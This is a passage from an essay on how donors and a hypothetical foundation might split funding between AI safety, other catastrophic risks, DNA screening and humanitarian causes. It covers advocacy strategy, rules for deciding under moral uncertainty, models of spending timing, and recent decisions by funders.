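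His warning has become more relevant as donors turn from elite institutions to social media. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science show SciShow that had 1.8 million views. Sponsorship can reach people who would never read a policy paper, but opponents can point to the payment.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* also asks individuals to stay out of unrelated political debates. In its example, an astronomer finds that an asteroid has an even chance of striking the Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress but keeps posting about zoning reform between appearances, and people start to wonder whether she believes in the asteroid. The essay concludes that AI safety advocates should take part in the politics their goal requires, such as controls on computing power and international treaties, and avoid subjects like housing, immigration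 and the Middle East. It recommends that organisations take no position on unrelated issues, that people in public roles keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement seek champions in both parties.

The analogy is less convincing when the other cause is relieving severe suffering. An astronomer who also gave money to a malaria charity would seem normal, and one who refused to call malaria a tragedy would seem stranger than one with views on zoning. The asteroid also has a 50% chance of hitting, whereas someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% thinks humanity has a 95% chance of surviving, and so has good reason to care about the world the survivors will live in.

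One reply to the essay mentions Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who posts about many subjects but makes clear that he takes climate change seriously. The essay's author answered that Stallman's poor communication had repeatedly hurt his cause. Both rely on one man's career, which could support either conclusion.

### Did climate campaigners polarise their own cause?

The essay's main historical example is climate change. Campaigners presented it as a threat to everybody's children, yet it became a partisan issue in the United States. The essay gives three reasons: threatened industries spent heavily to make climate action look left-wing, the proposed solutions already appealed to the left, and activists took sides on many unrelated issues. Only the last reason supports staying silent about other causes, and the essay does not measure how much it mattered.

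Good evidence from research on polarisation supports the point about solutions. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) asked Americans whether they accepted a scientific forecast of warming after reading about a way to deal with it. Among Republicans, 55% accepted the forecast when the solution relied on the free market, but only 22% did when it relied on government regulation. If people react to AI the same way, a proposal to license AI companies will make some conservatives doubt the danger even if no advocate mentions housing.

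*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) studied several decades of climate coverage and opinion polls and found that Republicans became more sceptical partly in reaction to the Democratic politicians they saw in the news. This supports the essay's advice to find champions in both parties. The essay names Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn among the Republicans who already worry about AI. A movement that belonged only to the left would have little influence on a Republican president.

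Other research shows that linking causes doesn't always drive people away, which counts against a strict rule of sticking to one cause. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining Climate, Economic, and Social Policy*, asked Americans to judge packages of policies. Adding measures such as affordable housing or a higher minimum wage to a climate plan increased support for it overall. The real gain might be smaller, because people in a survey don't see an opponent's advertisements attacking the package.

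The American pattern isn't universal either. One reader of the essay cited polling in which prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, split almost evenly on climate action. AI also fits less neatly into party politics, because regulating technology companies sounds left-wing and beating China sounds right-wing.

### Acknowledging a cause without campaigning for it

The two strategies are partly compatible, because acknowledging another cause is different from campaigning for it. The foundation's AI institute can say in one sentence that malaria is terrible, without hiring anybody to work on it or taking sides in an election, and almost nobody in either party will object. A public position on immigration would be much riskier, since a large part of the audience would disagree. The strategies do conflict over campaigns such as protecting children from chatbots, which McCoy would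 bring into one movement and Leicht would leave to separate groups.

Advocates can also say that other work is worth less at the margin without calling it worthless. Suppose the institute believes that its next $1 million will do 20 times as much good as the same money spent on nets. It could explain this in either of two ways:

- "Malaria won't matter if AI kills us all, so money spent on nets is wasted."
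- "Nets save a life for about $5,500, and we want people to keep buying them. We think the next dollar would save more lives in AI safety, and we can show you why."

Both speakers would send the dollar to the same place. But the dismissive version is also wrong on most estimates of the risk, since a 10% chance of extinction in ten years' time lowers the value of a net by only about 8%. The other version gives the malaria charity a claim it can check and dispute. It will not satisfy people who believe those in need today must come first, because they disagree with the priority itself, not just its wording.

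A speaker can also show concern for others without mentioning a second cause. In the replies to *AI Safety Policy Won’t Go On Like This*, one outsider complained that the movement still seemed to be only about preventing AI from killing people. Another reader defended that narrow focus in terms that would be hard to call indifferent, saying they wanted "everyone's children and grandchildren to get to live as well".

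### When professed concern looks insincere

Sympathetic statements can backfire if no action follows. A critic who hears that the AI institute cares deeply about poverty may check its accounts and find that it has never spent money on the problem. Joining other people's campaigns can also backfire if the motive is hidden. Sherman tells people that extinction is his main concern, but a parent who discovered that a child-safety group was secretly recruiting for another cause might feel used.

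The institute could back up its words with money. If it gave 1% of its $25 million grant to malaria nets, it would save about 45 lives. On its own estimate that AI work does 20 times as much good, the gift would do as much good as spending the money on AI only if the goodwill made the other 99% about 1% more effective. Winning one important ally might be enough. But the foundation might object that it gave the money for AI research, and critics could dismiss a 1% gift as public relations. Coefficient Giving has a stronger claim to care about both, because its $1 billion for GiveWell's charities in 2026 matches what it has allocated to all catastrophic risks.

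A small institute can be credible more easily by promising less. It can say that it does not work on poverty and is glad that others do. It can credit ethics researchers when it uses their findings, and defend them when doing so might harm the institute, as Hinton could have done for Gebru in 2020.

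## How can the split be set under uncertainty?

After studying every forecast and budget, the foundation's board may still be unsure what matters most. Suppose its credence, or degree of belief, is 60% in a view that favours work on the AI transition, 25% in one that favours other catastrophes and 15% in one that favours humanitarian causes. The board needs a rule for using these credences to divide its $100 million.

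Newberry and Ord (2021) explain in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that following the most likely view is unreliable because the result depends on how views are counted. Under this rule, the board would give everything to AI, which it is 60% sure should come first. But if it split that 60% into three different AI views at 20% each, the view favouring other catastrophes would become the most likely, at 25%, and the whole budget would go to those risks, even though the board's total confidence in putting AI first hadn't changed.

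They compare several rules using a diner, Kira, who is unsure whether animals matter morally. If she follows her most likely view, to which she gives a 40% chance, she orders pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams, which has a 50% chance because two of her other views allow it. If she also considers how wrong each dish might be, she would probably order lentil curry.

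### Scores for the worked case

Most rules require a score for every option under each view, not only for the top-ranked one. The table uses invented scores for the good done by each $1 million. Under every view, the best option scores 10 and the worst scores 1. DNA screening represents dual-benefit work.

| View the board finds plausible | Credence | AI transition | Other catastrophes | DNA screening | Humanitarian causes |
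|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI comes first | 60% | 10 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Other catastrophes come first | 25% | 3 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Present suffering comes first | 15% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Average, weighted by credence | | 6.9 | 4.6 | 6.25 | 2.35 |

### Maximise expected value

This rule selects the option that does the most good on average across the views. If returns never fall, the AI transition gets the whole $100 million, because its average of 6.9 is the highest. People reason the same way about ordinary uncertainty, as when someone unsure whether it will rain considers both the chance of rain and how unpleasant it would be to get wet.

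The best objection is that the views may have no common scale. The table assumes that a 10 from the AI view is worth the same as a 10 from the humanitarian view. Newberry and Ord discuss this way of giving theories equal influence, but they report that philosophers have no accepted method for comparing theories. If the humanitarian view's scores were all five times as high, humanitarian causes would average 8.35 and the AI transition 7.5, so all the money would go to malaria nets.

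A view on which the stakes are enormous can also determine most of the budget, even if it has little credence. If another view with 1% credence gave a project a score of 1,000, it would add 10 points to that project's average, more than the AI transition gets from all three views together. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. The largest estimates of the future population have the same effect.

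Diminishing returns change the best split even if the scores are right. If returns are logarithmic and no other donor funds these areas, the best split is proportional to the averages: $34 million to the AI transition, $23 million to other catastrophes, $31 million to DNA screening and $12 million to humanitarian causes. But other donors spend heavily on AI safety, which would move more of the $100 million elsewhere.

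### Divide the budget by credence

Under worldview diversification, the board divides the money among the views in proportion to its credence in each, giving them $60 million, $25 million and $15 million. This doesn't require the views to have a common measure of good.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* defends a looser version of this rule. The funder divides its money among four outlooks, on global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals, according to how credible it finds each one. It argues that some disagreements about value have no neutral solution. For example, work against factory farming may look far better than global health work if animal suffering matters even a little, but it is worthless if that suffering doesn't matter at all, and more data will not settle which is right. Coefficient Giving admits that its position is controversial in philosophy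 and that it has no precise formula for the shares.

The main objection is that the rule can produce a split that is worse than necessary by every view's standards. In the worked case, DNA screening gets no funding because it ranks first under none of the views, though it scores very highly under two. Coefficient Giving concedes that its approach will not maximise impact by any single standard.

The rule can also lead the board to treat a question of fact as one of values. If the board's 60% comes partly from expecting advanced AI in 2027, a bad forecast could direct money to AI work for years, with moral humility as the justification. The board should include its beliefs about dates in its estimates of what each project will achieve, and use the credences only for disagreements that evidence can't resolve.

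### Bargain between views

Newberry and Ord, developing an idea Bostrom suggested in 2006, ask the decision-maker to imagine a parliament of moral views. Each view gets seats in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it, and its delegates can negotiate before they vote. Under majority rule, the 60 AI delegates would win every vote. Newberry and Ord therefore prefer a vote in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so that minorities always have something to bargain with.

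If the delegates make no deal, there is a 60% chance that all the money goes to AI, a 25% chance that it goes to other catastrophes and a 15% chance that it goes to humanitarian causes. On average each view does exactly as well as it would by spending its own share. But they can do better. Suppose the delegates for other catastrophes offer to put their $25 million into DNA screening if the AI delegates match it. The AI transition then gets $35 million, screening $50 million and humanitarian causes $15 million:

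| View | Average score without a deal | Score with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes first | 690 | 715 |
| Other catastrophes come first | 445 | 470 |
| Present suffering comes first | 260 | 285 |

The delegates for all three views gain from the deal, so they all have a reason to vote for it, and it is certain to win if they do. The AI and catastrophe delegates gain because they score screening at 7. If they scored it at 6.5, they would gain nothing, and below that they would refuse the deal.

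This rule's weakness is that it leaves a lot open. Other deals would also benefit everybody, and some would favour the AI delegates more, but we can't observe who would bargain hardest because the delegates are imaginary. Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a family of solutions. Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool lets users enter their own credences, and its methods include three kinds of voting and two kinds of bargaining, according to *Navigating donation dilemmas*. Rethink Priorities warns that a minority with very strong views may have almost no influence under one method and a great deal under another. A board could therefore try several methods until one produced the budget it already wanted.

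### Limit the chance of achieving nothing

On Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate, $100 million of AI work has about a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. The board may dislike spending everything on work that will almost certainly save nobody. A risk-averse rule limits the chance of saving nobody, but usually reduces the average benefit.

Suppose the board insists on being fairly sure of saving at least 5,000 people. At GiveWell's average of $5,500 a life, that requires $27.5 million of nets. The board can then spend the other $72.5 million on the option with the highest average, which is the AI transition. A target of 1,000 lives would need only $5.5 million, and 10,000 would need $55 million. The rule doesn't determine which target is right.

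The best reason to reject this rule comes from Coefficient Giving. Unlike an investor, a philanthropist has no equivalent of bankruptcy and can take bigger risks. Other donors will save thousands of people from malaria whether or not this foundation does, so the board may be paying mainly to feel sure of its own contribution. If the board worried about how the world turns out instead of its own record, risk aversion could push it the other way, towards spending extra to prevent the worst outcomes, including extinction.

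### Which choices drive the result

The same credences produce five very different budgets, in millions of dollars:

| Rule | AI transition | Other catastrophes | DNA screening | Humanitarian causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, constant returns | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value, falling returns | 34 | 23 | 31 | 12 |
| Divide by credence | 60 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Bargain | 35 | 0 | 50 | 15 |
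| Save at least 5,000 people | 72.5 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 |

The first two rows use the same rule, but their AI allocations differ by $66 million, so the assumption about returns matters as much as the philosophy. The board can learn something about returns by asking grantees what they would do with twice the money, which is easier than working out how to compare value across moral theories.

The rules also respond differently when credences change. If 10 points of credence moved from the AI view to the one favouring other catastrophes, dividing the money by credence would move $10 million. With constant returns, maximising expected value would move all $100 million from AI to DNA screening. The averages would then be 6.25 for screening and 6.2 for AI, so choosing the wrong one would lose less than 1% of the expected value. The board should worry less about these close choices than about whether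 it has left out a good option. Two of the five budgets include a large grant for screening, which they could not have done if nobody had listed it as an option.

### Spend now or save?

The board also has to decide how quickly to spend each share. Money saved earns interest and can pay for better projects later, but advanced AI may arrive before the board spends it.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on gaining influence over AI development. Research and influence add up to "preparedness", though each can lose value as technology and companies change. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The model weights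 the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives that year, and finds the spending schedule with the highest total chance of success.

The best yearly spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's capital, depends on the median date for AGI and on how hard it is to make AI safe:

| Difficulty | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
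| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The AI safety community was then spending at most 3% a year. In the model, a funder does better to save more if safety is hard and AGI is far off, because it can wait until it has enough money to reach the level of spending where extra money helps most. If AGI is close, waiting is rarely worthwhile. If the foundation's AI share were $60 million, it would spend about $18 million this year at a rate of 30%, or about $7 million at 12%.

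Cook and Corlouer also consider a "fire alarm", a short period in which everybody knows that AGI is about to arrive. If funders could still spend a tenth of their money usefully in the last six months before AGI, the value of the best schedule would rise by 36%. This gives the board a reason to keep a small reserve and plan how to use it. Surprisingly, the possibility of an alarm also raises the best spending rate before the alarm.

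The percentages are rough. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that the model keeps the rate of diminishing returns fixed and represents other people's research poorly. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the model's 2% yearly discount was much too high if it stood for existential risks other than AI. The discount also covers outside research that makes the funder's own less useful, so it could be higher than those risks alone would justify. But a discount that is too high would make early spending look better than it is. The inputs are also four years old and assume the funder starts with about $4 billion. The finding that short timelines favour fast spending is more dependable than any figure in the table.

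Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to estimate the value of a better forecast. A funder who was nearly certain of AGI around 2039, and then became nearly certain of 2027, would gain about 40% by changing its schedule. A funder whose forecast moved the other way would gain about 20%. But moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the earlier date would barely alter the best schedule. The board therefore doesn't need to settle every dispute between forecasters before it starts spending.

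For humanitarian causes, short timelines might favour faster giving for a different reason. ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who had pledged to donate part of their income, reasoned in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* that they will not be around to help anybody in 2040 if superintelligence goes badly, and that nobody will need much help if it goes well, so both outcomes favour giving to global health now.

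One commenter challenged the assumption that only those two outcomes are possible. If AI replaced most workers, billions of people might need help while savings grew very quickly, so a donor who had waited could do more. Cook answered that money will most likely be useless after AGI, either because people have lost control or because the economy no longer resembles today's. Models can also disagree because they make different assumptions about the value of money after AGI. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes that leftover money still has value, which makes saving more attractive. Another commenter, Jackson Wagner, thought it unwise to save for one particular future. He expected a transition period in which donors would know more about what to fund but would face far more competition.

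New donors give the board another reason to act quickly. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), by someone who works in AI safety communications and policy, argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because new organisations need years to earn officials' trust and later donors can only expand groups that already exist. The essay also suggests donor swaps, in which one donor gives to AI safety now and another promises to support the first donor's preferred cause later. A swap lets donors with different priorities trade over time, but the one who gives first has to trust the other. A later payment for malaria nets may also arrive after a successful AI transition has made them unnecessary.

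### What funders, advisers and governments have decided

Coefficient Giving is increasing its spending on both AI safety and biosecurity. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity commitments grew from $30 million to $65 million and then to more than $150 million. It is scaling up because it expects advanced AI sooner and because new donors may soon need organisations ready to use their money. One team plans specifically for advanced AI arriving within a few years, while the others hedge across different dates.

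In July, Coefficient Giving also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the funder expects more money for global health and wants to fill the best gaps before they become more expensive. A secondary reason is that a safe AI transition could make the world so rich that poor countries need less aid. To spend this much, the funder will now pay up to about $100 for a year of healthy life, twice its previous limit. It warns that the extra money may never arrive.

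AI and global health each get about 47% of the roughly $2.15 billion for these three areas, and biosecurity gets 7%. The shares don't reveal the funder's credences, because GiveWell can absorb money much faster than most biosecurity groups. People inside the organisation disagreed about the reasoning. Alexander Berger, one of the leaders behind the decision, saw the safer GiveWell grants as a modest extra form of worldview diversification, while his colleague Otis Reid thought the ordinary comparison of returns already covered this.

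Critics object to the split for several reasons. Dalva, a forum user, argues that over ten years donations to AI, biosecurity or American democracy would do much more good than donations to global health, though he gives no estimates. GiveWell's recent decision to lower its grant threshold from eight times its benchmark to six gives him some support, because the weakest grants it funds may now do a quarter less good per dollar. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* raises the concern that when one funder dominates, a mistake in its reasoning spreads through the whole system. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that good AI safety projects often wait three to six months for an answer from the big funders. Coefficient Giving says it has sped up, and approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, but its staff's time still limits what it can do.

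80,000 Hours cannot divide its attention so easily, because it has one website and a small staff. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) gives three main reasons for the change: AGI by 2030 was plausible, laws and norms were not yet fixed, and the organisation lacked the staff to cover AI properly while also writing about everything else. The organisation continued to list jobs in other fields but applied a stricter standard to them, and it would still cover pandemics where AI makes them more dangerous.

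One critic, Rockwell, wanted a separate organisation for AI, because a careers service with 13 years of public trust would be hard to replace. If AI is five years away, she argued, nuclear and pandemic specialists need to do their best work now. Another critic, zdgroff, cited a survey in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they would not have joined if it had not focused on their top cause. A narrower service might therefore miss potential recruits, including some who would later have moved to AI. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that the other work remained incredibly valuable and that the decision was only about where the organisation's next efforts would do most good.

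Funds open to many catastrophic risks can also end up concentrated on one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave most of its 2025 money to AI because its evaluators and donors favoured it, and it reserved no share for nuclear groups. A fixed minimum for each risk would prevent this, but would sometimes mean funding weaker projects. Timing also matters within AI grants. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, paid for polling and media work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions while they were politically vulnerable, arguing that defending them costs far less than rebuilding them. The argument is plausible, but Leicht's warning about manufactured public concern could apply to polling that AI safety donors pay for.

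Governments have mostly compared risks without dividing a budget between them. Britain's National Risk Register scores emergencies by likelihood and impact. Its 2023 edition gave a pandemic the highest impact score and a 5–25% chance within five years. It put AI among "chronic" risks, which build up slowly and received no score in the main ranking. Leaving AI unscored avoids inventing a probability, but a minister cannot use the ranking to decide between pandemic defences and AI.

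### A person, a foundation and a ministry

Somebody choosing a career can't easily spend 60% of each week on AI, 25% on nuclear war and 15% on malaria, because becoming good at any of them takes years. In the worked case, AI work averages 6.9 and work on other catastrophes 4.6, so nuclear policy is the better choice for a person who would be more than 1.5 times as effective there as in AI. For global health to be the better choice, a malaria specialist would need to be about three times as effective there as in AI. Those are fairly modest advantages for someone with ten years' experience.

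Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, uses a similar argument about experience to explain why animal welfare grantmakers will probably stay in their field. He still wants them to prepare for AI, for example by funding work on the laws that would let people sell cultured meat if AI made it cheap. A reader found it strange to believe that AGI was so near and not reconsider one's field, and Conrad agreed that he might be in denial. Specialists can guard against such denial by getting an outside opinion on how well they would do in AI work. They can also hedge by working on one danger and donating to another.

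A foundation needn't divide its money in the proportions that would be ideal for the whole world. If Coefficient Giving spends $1 billion on AI safety, this foundation's $60 million adds only 6%, while $25 million for nuclear risk would nearly double the philanthropic funding recorded for that area in 2021. Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors may do better to concentrate on one area. Keeping several areas makes sense mainly if the foundation has staff who can judge them, or expects to expand one quickly when the evidence changes.

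Ministries have less freedom to follow one view because they act for citizens who disagree. A health ministry could not drop pandemic defence because it had decided that AI mattered more. It would usually fund a basic level of protection against each serious danger, then use cost-benefit analysis to decide where extra money goes. Unlike a foundation, a ministry can also require AI companies to report incidents. This may cost the treasury little, so the ministry can still spend most of its budget on vaccines and hospitals. Parliaments usually approve money year by year, so a ministry that wants to act quickly in an AI emergency needs legal powers and a contingency fund in place beforehand.

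### When to change the split

The board should decide in advance what would change its mind, since people rarely notice gradual evidence against a plan they have publicly defended. When 80,000 Hours moved towards AI, it promised to look for signs that the new plan was failing. A forum user, untanglerfish, asked it to commit to returning to a broader focus if AI investment or test results fell short of stated levels by 2030.

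Cook's results suggest ignoring small movements in forecasts. For the foundation, these events would justify a new calculation before the next yearly review:

| Event | What the board should reconsider |
|---|---|
| Its probability of advanced AI within five years moves by more than 20 points | How fast to spend, and which slow projects to renew |
| Leading forecasters expect a milestone by a certain date and it does not happen | How much to trust their later dates |
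| Governments agree on a slowdown that inspectors can check | Projects that need five or ten years |
| A nuclear crisis, or the collapse of a major arms-control agreement | Quick grants to groups that already have contacts on both sides |
| A new pathogen starts spreading, or AI gives far more people the knowledge to make one | Protective equipment, monitoring and DNA screening |
| A large donor enters or leaves a field | What the next dollar achieves there |
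| A trial of air filters or another defence produces a clear result | Estimates of how much similar work can do |

The scores can be used to estimate how large a change would alter the ranking. If a new donor doubled the total budget for AI safety, the value of the next AI dollar would fall from 6.9 to 3.45, assuming logarithmic returns. That is below the values for both DNA screening and other catastrophes. A crash in AI companies' shares could raise the value of the next AI dollar. After a nuclear crisis, work on other catastrophes would overtake AI if its average value rose by more than half. An increase in the danger would not be enough on its own, because the grants also have to arrive in time to reduce it.

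Frequent changes to the split can also do harm, because a group that gains or loses half its income after every forecast can't keep experienced staff. The board might therefore promise three years of basic funding and adjust only the rest. The board can also decide in advance which grants it would make in an emergency. Conrad points out that in 2023 and 2024 global health donors mostly failed to plan for a second Trump presidency, though the odds were about even, and many were unprepared when the American aid cuts came.
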